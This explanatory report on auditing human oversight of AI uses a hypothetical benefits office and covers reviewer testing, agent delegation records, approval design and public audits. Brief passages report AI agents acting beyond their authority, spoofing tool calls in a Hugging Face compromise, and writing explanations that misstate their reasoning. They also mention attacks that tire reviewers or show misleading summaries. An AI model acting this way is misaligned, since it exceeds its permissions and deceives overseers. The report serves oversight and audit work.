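| 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.4 | 1.9 | Some ability, great reluctance (the benefits office) |
| 76 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 1.4 | 0 | The same ability, no reluctance |
| 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0 | 1.2 | No ability; a few rejections at random |
| 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | −2.6 | No ability shown; rejects everything |

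The office's d′ is rough because it depends on a false alarm rate too small to measure with 100 control cases. If the true rate is 1%, d′ is about 1.2, and if it is 0.1%, d′ is about 1.9. The threshold is high in both cases, so the evidence that reviewers are reluctant to flag errors is stronger than the estimate of how well they can detect them.

The theory assumes that the caseworkers weigh the evidence in every case, but they could get the same score by judging 12 cases in 100 perfectly and confirming the rest unread. The examiner therefore needs to look at the records of the 88 errors they missed. Where nobody opened the document that revealed the error, the caseworker probably confirmed the case without weighing the evidence, so neither ability nor reluctance would explain the miss.

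When a caseworker misses an error after opening the right document, the examiner can repeat the test away from the queue. She gives caseworkers ten minutes per case and asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the flag is to be wrong. If they rate the seeded errors well above the control cases, they can tell the difference, but something about the job is stopping them from acting on it. For example, they may have to explain a rejection in writing but not a confirmation, or a manager may query every override. If the ratings are about the same, caseworkers need training or better information, and encouraging them to reject more flags would only lead them to reject more correct ones.

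Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs. Seeded tests are harder to run for these because the office must first choose a standard of fairness. An examiner can establish that a deposit was a loan repayment, but whether the model treats self-employed claimants unfairly depends on the standard chosen. A caseworker looking at a single file may also have no way of noticing the unfairness.

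### Experiments with doctors

Controlled experiments suggest that the office's low score wouldn't be unusual. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether 48 physicians would notice an AI system failing. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a system, after being told that it had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had in fact set the advice themselves, so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and always wrong in the last ten.

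The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The advice in the last block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 42% of answers that were wrong all matched the system's advice. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed them.

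Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's advice. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, even though designers often recommend answering first because it makes people think for themselves. The accuracy of the group's first answers stayed about the same throughout, but they became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

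The trial is small and artificial in several ways:

- Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were medical students in their final year, although experience made no difference to the results.
- The participants worked in a laboratory with recordings only, and could not examine a patient or see other clinical information.
- The system always got worse in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the later blocks.
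- In the last block the sound and the picture came from different recordings, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to the wrong advice alone.

Real faults are often subtler than those of a system that is always wrong, and doctors in a clinic have less time than those in the test, so some of the test conditions may make errors easier to catch than they are in practice.

Wrong advice also misled people in other experiments, but the results differ on how well experience protects them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was right and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. The drop was concentrated among trainees in their early years, while advanced trainees'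 accuracy held steady.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

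All three experiments concern medical images or sounds. A caseworker compares documents with rules and can phone the claimant, which may make errors easier to find. But she has 2.4 minutes, and AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that automation bias is a particular risk when people are short of time or have a high workload.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argued that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising systems that should face more scrutiny. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

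The benefits office fits this description well. It catches about one in eight mistakes, but it tells claimants that a caseworker reviews every flag, which most people would take to mean that it catches most of them.

EDPS (2025) accepts much of the criticism. It says that simply including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and that organisations must not use that person to deflect accountability. It also lists mistaken assumptions behind oversight, including that operators know what to do and can do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to decide better than people, then rely on those same people to catch its mistakes.

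Green's argument is strongest against rules that assume, without checking, that oversight works. Review can still be useful. The benefits office's caseworkers catch about two of the 16 wrong flags on an average day, and without them the office would wrongly stop those claimants' payments too. Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve both. The justification matters because testing reviewers can't settle whether an office should use a model to stop payments.

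### Evidence before deployment

An office has to define success before it can produce such evidence. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible criteria: people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people working without it. Their participants did not meet both criteria in any block. In the first block, they scored below the AI's 90%. In the later blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than participants had done unaided.

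The benefits office could test both criteria before it switches the model on. It would use a few hundred old claims with known answers to compare the model alone, caseworkers alone, and caseworkers with the model, giving the caseworkers as much time as they will have in practice. If caseworkers alone do best, the office can't justify the model on accuracy, though the model might still save time.

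It could also set a pass mark based on the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it decides that at most 1% of flags may end in a wrongly stopped payment. If 8% of flags are wrong and reviewers catch a share *s* of them, the requirement is:

0.08 × (1 − *s*) ≤ 0.01, so *s* ≥ 87.5%

In a test with 100 seeded errors, reviewers would have to catch at least 94 for the whole 95% interval to lie above 87.5%. No plausible amount of training would raise the number the office's reviewers catch from 12 to 94, so the office would have to improve the model or stop using it for this purpose. If the model got only 2% of flags wrong, reviewers would need to catch half of the errors.

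Reviewers are most likely to improve accuracy when they have information that the model lacks, such as the claimant's letter in case 20417. They also need enough experience and time to decide the case unaided, and a way of rejecting the output that is no more burdensome than accepting it. Training and displays of the model's confidence may help, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes their benefits as inconsistent, so an office should test them in its own setting before relying on them.

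Some faults are easier to find by looking at many cases together. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor how results vary over time and between patient groups. In the benefits office, a caseworker might not notice that an update had raised the share of wrong flags from 8% to 16%, but a team leader who had 50 random cases decided again each week would probably see the change within about a month.

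## Records and approvals for AI agents

The benefits model gives one recommendation per claim, and a caseworker can judge it before anything happens to the claimant. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and using tools, such as a database search, a payment system or another agent. It may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result, and some may be irreversible. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent given the same instruction twice may call different tools in a different order. An examiner therefore can't infer from the instruction what the agent did, and needs a record of each action and of the authority behind it.

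### A task in five steps

Suppose the benefits office tries out an agent that investigates flagged claims. At 09:58 on 9 June 2026, the caseworker Novak tells this "case agent" to look into claim 23120 and suspend the claimant's payments if she has undeclared income. The task then runs like this:

| Step | Time | Action | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | The case agent reads the claimant's file | Benefits office |
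| 2 | 10:02 | It requests three months of her bank transactions | Bank-data company |
| 3 | 10:05 | It hands the case to a second agent, the payment agent, to check her entitlement and act on the result | Supplier that runs the payment agent |
| 4 | 11:20 | The payment agent suspends her payments | Payment agency |
| 5 | 11:21 | The case agent sends her a letter | Mailing company |

Each organisation's log may be accurate, but none covers the whole task. For step four, an ordinary application log at the payment agency would contain something like this:

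> 11:20:07, account payment-agent, suspend payments, claim 23120, success

The entry shows what happened, when, and which account did it, but doesn't mention Novak or the case agent. According to Tallam, existing authorisation systems typically keep only one member of a delegation chain, usually the most recent caller, which here is the payment agent.

### Who authorised step four

The office's own log shows that Novak started a task on this claim that morning, but not that the task led to step four. Suppose that at 09:30 the team leader had told the same case agent to have payments suspended on every claim with undeclared wages. Either instruction could have led to step four, and the logs would look the same either way. In Janssen's terms, the record lacks the relation between the action and someone's authority.

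Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk, prove a general version of this. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. If neither the logged events nor the causal links between them indicate which delegation each event belongs to, more than one assignment of events to delegations will fit the logs, and no analysis of those logs can identify the right one.

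The worked example contains a slip. It assigns six actions in two traces to two delegations, first by trace and then by tool, but both methods give the same answer because all three actions in the first trace use the file store Drive and none in the second does. Moving one action to the other delegation would fix the example, and the proof doesn't depend on it. The proof does assume that the logs contain no clue to the delegation, but real logs often do. For example, if Novak's task was the only one running that day, an examiner could safely connect it to step four.

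Distributed tracing gives a request an identifier and passes it to every call the request causes. This helps join the five logs, but it shows which request caused an action, not who authorized it. If the payment agent failed at first and tried again later under a new trace, one delegation would cover two traces. A single trace can also contain actions taken under several delegations.

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway between agents and their tools that attaches a delegation identifier to each action as it happens and links that delegation to any earlier one it came from. The office also needs rules about who may issue an identifier, and a way to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose identifier is missing because of a logging fault.

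### Whether the authority was still valid

Even if step four came from Novak's instruction, the authority might have lapsed by 11:20. In Tallam's model, an agent's authority is limited to what every member of the chain may do, and expired permissions don't count. Suppose these were the permissions:

| Member of the chain | Permissions | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Novak | Read claims, request bank data, suspend payments, send letters | 31 December 2026 |
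| Case agent | Read claims, request bank data, suspend payments, send letters | 11:00 on 9 June |
| Payment agent | Suspend payments, restore payments, change bank details | 31 December 2026 |

If *C*(*t*) is the set of permissions a member holds at time *t*, the payment agent's authority on this task is:

*C*(*t*) of Novak ∩ *C*(*t*) of the case agent ∩ *C*(*t*) of the payment agent

At 10:30 the only permission all three held was to suspend payments, so the payment agent could have suspended them but not changed the claimant's bank details. By 11:20 the case agent's permissions had expired, so the three no longer had any permission in common. The log recorded "success" because the payment agent's own account still worked.

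A person can also withdraw authority before it expires. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), an architecture proposal without performance results, defines a delegation by its scope, expiry, link to a parent and terms of revocation. If the claimant had phoned at 10:40 with an explanation and Novak had cancelled the task, the cancellation would have had to reach an agent run by another company.

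To establish who authorised step four and whether the authority was valid, an examiner needs:

- Novak's instruction, and evidence that Novak could suspend payments that day
- the terms of both handovers, from Novak to the case agent and from the case agent to the payment agent, with their permissions and expiry times
- any cancellation, and the time it reached the payment agent
- the check that the payment system made at 11:20, and the version of the rules it applied
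- the exact action, including the claim number, start date and length of the suspension

Formats designed for agents can still omit some of this information. The session log proposed in *Agentic process evidence* must identify the software that ran the agent and list events in order, but a link to the parent session is optional. The signed statement that accompanies the log must name an accountable owner, but neither record has a dedicated field for the scope or expiry of the owner's delegation.

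### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, one of which is auditability. It requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the task and afterwards. The report divides the duties as follows:

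| Who | Duty | What it could mean for claim 23120 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning; let users inspect what the agent did | The payment agent's log includes the length of the suspension, and Novak can look it up |
| Deployer | Configure logging for its own use, protect the logs, and use alerts to support incident response | The office gets an alert when an agent acts after its task has expired |
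| Whoever runs the orchestration | Keep the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations | All five records carry the same delegation identifier |

Orchestration software assigns work to agents and connects them. In this task, it is unclear who runs that software, because the office operates the case agent and the supplier operates the payment agent. Each could reasonably expect the other to link the records, so their contract should name one of them to do it.

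A separate principle, traceable identity, is that developers should design agents to carry verifiable proof of who authorised them and for what. Organisations also need a policy for agents that keep running after the session in which someone authorised them. The agents' credentials could expire, pass to someone else or require fresh authorisation. The payment agent acted 75 minutes after receiving the case, so the office would have needed such a policy.

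Bengio and colleagues also claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This overstates the position in the EU, where Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require tamper-evidence.

### What the OWASP standard requires of an approval

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of 191 testable requirements from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes software security guidance. It assigns each requirement to one of three levels and recommends at least the second level for most production systems.

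With the four approval fields that *Agentic process evidence* quotes from the standard (approver, time, action and outcome), an examiner could find out that Novak approved a one-month suspension of claim 23120 at 10:50. The fields don't show which documents Novak saw. They also don't prevent an agent from using the approval for something else. A draft of the chapter on agents from April 2026, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, has stricter conditions for that:

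- The approval request shows the complete parameters of the action, without shortening them.
- The approval covers only those exact parameters, that requester and that context.
- It works once.
- It expires after a set time.

If Novak approved a one-month suspension and the agent then submitted an indefinite one, the parameters would not match and the system should refuse it. The draft also requires a fresh authorisation check on every call that considers the agent's own permissions and the person's delegation separately. That check would have blocked step four at 11:20, whereas a good record would have revealed the problem only later.

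According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the final version 1.0 includes run-time authorisation and human approval for high-impact actions. Its numbering differs from the draft's. Requirement 9.4.3 concerned tamper-evident logs in the draft, but in version 1.0 it concerns the regular replacement of agents' credentials. An auditor who cites a requirement number without the version could therefore lead a supplier to fix the wrong thing.

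The payment agency may not want to rely on the office's log for proof of Novak's approval. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes a receipt that the agency could check itself. The approver uses their own key to sign a hash of the action, together with the policy it falls under and the period in which the approval is valid. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document, not a standard. A valid receipt would show that someone used Novak's key to approve this action, but not that Novak had read the request.

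Privacy rules can keep a person's original instruction to an agent out of the logs. A March 2026 draft of OWASP's logging chapter, *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, requires logs to include details such as the user, session, model version and a hash of the input, but excludes the text of prompts and responses by default. This protects claimants' data, but it also excludes Novak's instruction to the case agent, which is a prompt. The office would have to keep that instruction elsewhere, with restricted access, or nobody could establish what Novak had delegated.

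### Which of these requirements are binding

Very little of this guidance is legally binding yet. The AI Act's articles on logging and oversight will cover the office's agent from December 2027 at the earliest. They apply to high-risk systems in operation. As *Agentic process evidence* notes, they don't automatically cover an AI tool used to develop another product, such as a coding agent that helped write the office's software.

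The suspension in step four is a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, if no person assesses it, however many AI agents took part.

The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, and compliance with OWASP's standard is voluntary. The office can still make parts of either binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract.

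Governments have also begun to publish guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise. Singapore's voluntary model framework calls for human approval at checkpoints triggered by high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits the user has set. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. In the United States, NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is considering how to identify and authorise agents. In that summary, none of the three specifies what an approval record must contain.

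### Approval requests that nobody has time to read

The office could require a caseworker to approve every step. With 200 flags a day and five steps per flag, the agents would send 1,000 requests a day. The caseworkers' eight hours a day would allow about 29 seconds per request, and most requests would be for harmless steps, such as opening a file. Caseworkers would soon learn that approving a request is nearly always correct.

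Bengio and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, and report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity described it to the US government as a core vulnerability. These companies sell agents and benefit when their products interrupt customers less, so their account deserves some caution. But it fits the evidence from baggage screening that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

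Anthropic's measurements of agents in use suggest that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Experienced users more often let agents proceed without approval, but also interrupted them more often. Bengio and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size. More interruptions would be reassuring only if users were interrupting the right actions, which a count of interruptions can't show.

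Alternatively, the agent could request approval only for consequential actions. If the caseworkers approved only the suspension and its letter, in a single request, they would have 200 requests a day and 2.4 minutes for each. If the agent closed 120 of the 200 flags as explained and proposed suspension for the other 80, they would have six minutes per request. Nobody would check the 120 closed flags individually, but a mistake there would lose the office money rather than deprive a claimant of her income, so checking a sample might be enough.

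This approach requires someone to decide in advance which actions are consequential. It can also miss harm that comes from a combination of routine steps, a problem Tallam emphasises. Reading bank transactions and sending a letter are both routine, but a letter that quotes another person's transactions discloses private data. Tallam's design can take account of the agent's earlier actions in the session. The office could, for example, require approval for any outgoing message the agent writes after reading bank data.

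Fewer requests help only if each one contains enough information to judge it. One approval method that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers for its agents sends the application the function's name and parameter values, which the application can present for a yes-or-no answer. A caseworker might see "suspend payments, claim 23120, one month", which is accurate but doesn't show whether the claimant has written to explain her deposits. AWS leaves the approval screen to the application, so the office would have to add the evidence itself.

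Replacing the parameters with a summary written by the agent would be risky. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The caseworker needs to see the exact action and the documents behind it on the same screen. The office could then run a seeded-error test on the approvals, using proposals with the wrong claim number or too long a suspension.

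### Whether an agent's written reasoning is evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. For step four, the reasoning might read: "Deposits of €640 in April and May look like wages. The claimant declared no income. Suspend payments." This resembles the reasons a caseworker would write. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log this reasoning, along with rejected plans and how any retrieved information influenced the agent.

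Research by Anthropic, supported by work at Google DeepMind, found that a model's written explanation doesn't always reflect the reasoning that produced its output. The log can therefore show that the model generated this explanation before the suspension, but can't establish that the deposits were the reason for the suspension.

The text is still a useful lead because an examiner can compare it with other records. If the bank-data company's log shows that the agent requested transactions only up to April, the May deposit either came from another source or doesn't exist. For this comparison, the examiner needs records that the agent can't write to. *Agentic process evidence* cites an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

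An examiner can also test the agent's stated reason by running the step again on a test copy with the deposits removed. Because agents vary from run to run, she should repeat the step many times both with and without them. If the agent suspends payments in 19 of 20 runs with the deposits and in 18 of 20 without them, the deposits made little difference, even if the agent gave them as its reason. She can run this test only if the office has kept the inputs and can still run the same model version. The test measures how the agent tends to behave on this claim, and the original run could have been an exception.

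The office therefore shouldn't give the claimant the agent's text as its reasons for suspending her payments. The caseworker who approves the suspension should write the reasons instead.

### When nobody examines the records

Complete records are useful only if someone reviews them. A 2026 incident involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, took place in June but wasn't discovered until August, and notification followed in September. These dates don't show whether the logs recorded the incident in June, but if they did, nobody used them to detect it for about two months.

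A similar delay at the benefits office would leave the claimant without payments from June to August and make the investigation harder. Bengio and colleagues note that orchestration software increasingly creates short-lived agents for single tasks and then destroys them, so the payment agent might no longer exist by August. Any of the five organisations might also have deleted its log by then.

The office could have found the problem the same day with a simple rule that compares the time of each suspension with the expiry of the delegation it relied on. The rule would have raised an alert at 11:20, and a caseworker could have restored the payments that afternoon. An examiner can check whether anyone responds to such alerts by having a test agent attempt a harmless action after its authority has expired, then measuring how long it takes someone to ask about it.

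## Classifying gaps, reporting them and checking the repair

A test result such as "600 cases have no review entry" doesn't tell a manager what to do. The office might have to fix a screen, hire staff or write to 600 claimants, depending on what went wrong and why. An auditor therefore turns each result into a finding with five parts:

- **Requirement:** the rule the organisation had to meet, and where it comes from
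- **Evidence:** what the auditor examined and what it contained
- **Difference:** how far the evidence falls short of the requirement
- **Cause:** why it falls short
- **Effect:** what this has done, or could do, to people

If no rule exists, the auditor can still report a weakness, but she shouldn't call it a breach.

The stated difference must also not go beyond the evidence. In 2026 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five uses had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The missing documentation is an auditability gap because the IRS can't show that it did the checks, but it isn't evidence that nobody did them.

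ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* adds that two of the five uses had no documented impact assessment. The auditor doesn't need the same caution here, because the federal rules require the document itself. If a rule requires an action instead, a missing document doesn't prove that nobody took the action.

### Faults of design and faults of operation

A control has a design fault if it would fail even when everyone followed it. It needs to be redesigned, because retraining staff won't help. A control has an operating fault if it would work but people or software don't carry it out. It then needs enforcement, training or a technical fix.

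The Mondaq commentary lists eight elements that an auditor can check to locate the fault: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. For example, the fault is in the design if the rulebook doesn't define what triggers a review, and in the operation if it does but the review still doesn't start.

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported both kinds of fault at the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models of its own in production. The tax office had required ethics assessments for all its data activities, including AI, since January 2022, but in August 2024 it had no completed assessment for 74% of the models. This is an operating fault, because the rule existed but staff didn't follow it. A panel set up in 2021 to handle difficult ethics questions had not met by April 2024. The panel was to meet only when needed, so this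 alone proves little, but few questions were likely to reach it while most models went unassessed.

The lack of monitoring was a design fault, because the tax office had no policies or procedures for monitoring its models. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models it had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. This was probably an oversight gap and not just missing paperwork, since nobody had instructions to monitor the models. For the models used on work-related expenses, the auditors found too little evidence that staff had documented whether the results were reproducible, which is an auditability gap.

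One of the seven recommendations covers both kinds of fault. In it, the auditors asked the tax office to specify the reproducibility and auditability requirements it lacked, and to complete the ethics assessments it had already made compulsory. The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations. The audit's overall verdict, "partly effective", applies to governance arrangements. The auditors were still developing the ability to test how AI tools work in practice.

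### Grading severity

The Australian National Audit Office also grades weaknesses in government bodies' financial controls as significant, moderate or minor. Its *Interim Report Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26* lists 118 findings from the previous year's interim audits: 83 minor, 31 moderate, two significant, and two significant breaches of legislation. Counting legal breaches separately is worth copying in AI audits, because whether a practice is legal doesn't determine how many people it harms.

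For AI decisions about people, an auditor could choose among the same three grades by asking four questions:

| Question | Minor | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How badly could a wrong decision hurt someone? | Inconvenience | A loss the person can bear until someone corrects it | Loss of income, home, health or liberty |
| How many people could it hurt? | A few, whom the organisation can name | A larger group that it can identify | Everyone the system deals with, or nobody knows |
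| Can the organisation undo the harm? | Fully and quickly | Later, or at some cost to the person | No |
| Can it still reconstruct what happened? | Yes | In part | No |

A finding is significant if two answers fall in the last column. It is moderate if one answer falls there or two fall in the moderate column, and minor otherwise. A wrong flag that caused a claimant to lose her home would therefore be a significant finding even if she were the only person affected. With an average score, the small number of victims would have offset the severity of the harm.

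The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and an organisation should set them before it sees any results. Many schemes also grade risks by likelihood, as the Australian tax office does. That works badly for auditability gaps, because the missing records are often the ones that would show how frequently something goes wrong. An auditor who enters "unlikely" for lack of evidence would give the office a better rating because its records are poor. The tax office's ratings for controls include a better option, "insufficient evidence".

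### A taxonomy of ten gaps

*ComplianceAtlas*, by Driouich and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus, classifies gaps in more detail for systems under the EU AI Act. Its taxonomy has 20 types of gap, including five for logging and five for human oversight. The examples in this table are from the benefits office.

| Type of gap | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event coverage deficit | Logs don't capture every "mandatory" category of event | The log records flags but not system errors |
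| Log structure non-compliance | Logs lack a "mandatory" field or don't link to the input and output | An entry gives a score but no claim number |
| Retention non-compliance | The stated retention period is under six months | The policy is to delete logs after four months |
| Automated capture absence | People keep the log by hand, or the system logs only a sample | Caseworkers list flags in a spreadsheet |
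| Audit traceability gap | Logs don't identify the system version well enough to reproduce a result | Nobody can tell which version scored a claim in March |
| Oversight underimplementation | Planned oversight measures are absent or only partly in place | A team leader's weekly check never started |
| Interface design deficit | No interface lets overseers understand the system and intervene | The screen shows a score and a "confirm" button |
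| Override capability gap | Overseers can't separately disregard, override and reverse an output in time | A caseworker can reject a flag but can't restore a payment |
| Notification gap | The system has no automatic alerts | Nobody hears that flags have doubled overnight |
| Operator enablement deficit | Overseers lack information about the system's abilities, limits and outputs | No guide explains what a score of 0.81 means |

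The logging types are auditability gaps and the others are oversight gaps. Most of the types describe design faults, so the taxonomy is a good list of questions for a supplier but misses much of what goes wrong later. The benefits office's 600 missing entries fit only loosely under event coverage, because its log covers reviews but lost some of them. No type describes a reviewer who has a good screen, a working reject button and proper instructions, yet confirms a flag without reading it or misses the error in it.

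The "mandatory" fields (the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and risk flags) go beyond what Article 12 lists for most systems. An auditor who finds no risk flags in the benefits model's log would need to cite another requirement, such as the office's contract with its supplier.

### An automated gap detector

Driouich and colleagues built the taxonomy into a tool that reads an organisation's written answers to a compliance questionnaire. The tool first looks for phrases that indicate whether a measure exists. An answer such as "no automated monitoring" triggers a gap, while a phrase confirming that a measure exists suppresses it, unless words like "partially" or "roadmap" qualify the confirmation. A language model handles ambiguous answers. The tool then compares all the answers, removes any gap that another answer clearly contradicts,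 and suggests repairs from a catalogue for those that remain.

The researchers tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported gaps that are real) and recall (the share of real gaps that the tool reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
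|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 0.800 | 0.865 | 0.831 |
| Best baseline, a language model given a few examples | 0.453 | 0.649 | 0.533 |

These shares imply that the tool reported 40 gaps, of which 32 were real, and missed five other real gaps. The baseline reported 53, of which 24 were real. Someone using the tool would have eight false gaps to check, compared with 29 for the baseline.

The sample is too small to show how the tool would perform elsewhere. With 37 gaps, a recall of 0.865 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.94. Even that may be too narrow, because it treats the gaps as independent when 15 of the 41 items concern a single computer vision system. The published breakdown of the test data shows only two logging gaps, one of structure and one of retention, so the tool's perfect score on retention seems to rest on one case. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is modest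 and that they didn't formally measure how far the two experts agreed.

The tool's main limitation is that it checks what an organisation writes about its logs, not the logs themselves, and a larger test wouldn't change that. If the benefits office wrote "a caseworker reviews every flag and the system records each review", nothing in that answer would lead the tool to report a gap. The final check could make this worse, because a confident answer to one question can remove a gap that the tool found in another. In preliminary tests, that check cut false positives from 69% to 12%, but at its most aggressive setting recall fell from 1.000 to 0.710.

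The tool could still help an auditor decide which of 50 suppliers' questionnaires to examine first. Because it assesses controls as suppliers describe them, the auditor needs to check each reported gap against the actual system. For important systems, the auditor also needs to check results that show no gaps.

### The Veterans Affairs audit

A questionnaire can also miss AI use that nobody has classified as important. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians use them.

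The inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared through an internal app. They classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. These prompts show that clinicians were using the tools for medical records, although a VA AI leader told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". Staff chose which prompts to share, so 79 out of 135 isn't an estimate of how much of the tools' use is clinical.

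The report's main findings divide between the two kinds of gap as follows:

| Finding | Kind of gap |
|---|---|
| The VA can't identify records made with AI | Auditability |
| It can't measure how widely staff use the tools for clinical work | Auditability |
| Its patient safety reporting system has no category for AI | Auditability |
| It didn't class the tools as high-impact, so the safeguards for high-impact AI didn't apply | Oversight |
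| Nobody centrally selects or evaluates the prompts clinicians use | Oversight |
| The AI teams introduced the tools without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety | Oversight |

The inspectors searched the safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This doesn't show that the tools are safe, because a safety manager might file a report under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, without knowing that AI had drafted the note that led to the error. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. They give no error rate for the VA's own tools, and it would be hard to calculate one without knowing which notes the tools had drafted.

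The oversight gaps are mostly faults of design. The VA did apply safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, because it had classed that tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools write new text. In Mondaq's terms, the trigger was faulty because it depended on how the VA classed each tool, so it missed clinicians who used a general tool for the same job.

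The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum published on 15 January, warned the department of the potential risk to patients five months before the full report. The VA then gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee.

The full report makes three recommendations. The department agreed in principle with the first, which is to define permitted clinical uses and who is responsible for oversight. It fully agreed with the other two, which are to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to include AI risks in patient safety programmes. It aims to complete all three by April 2027, and plans new guidance, performance checks before deployment and better tracking of AI incidents.

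None of the recommendations explicitly calls for a label on records made with AI. The department's plan promises "transparency mechanisms", which may or may not include one. An AI category in the reporting system helps only if the person filing the report knows AI was involved. The VA could therefore carry out much of the plan and still be unable to find the affected records. A simple retest would be to have clinicians draft 50 notes with the chat tools in a test system, mix them with 50 others, and ask the safety team to identify the AI-drafted ones from the records alone.

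### Three findings at the benefits office

An auditor could write up the three main results of the tests at the benefits office as follows. The causes given are ones that further investigation might plausibly uncover.

| | Missing review entries | Too little review time | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Office rule: a caseworker reviews each flag before the letter goes out | Office manual: a review takes ten minutes | Office target: at most 1% of flags end in a wrongly stopped payment, so reviewers must catch 87.5% of wrong flags |
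| Evidence | The ledger lists 12,000 cases; the review log covers 11,400 | Caseworkers had 480 hours for 11,400 recorded reviews | Reviewers rejected 12 of 100 seeded errors |
| Difference | The office can't show a review in 600 cases | 152 seconds per review, not 600 | 12%, not 87.5% |
| Cause | A second screen closes cases without writing to the review log | Nobody compared the workload with the hours | In 60 of the 88 misses, nobody opened the document with the error; in 28, caseworkers opened it but feared a manager would query a rejection |
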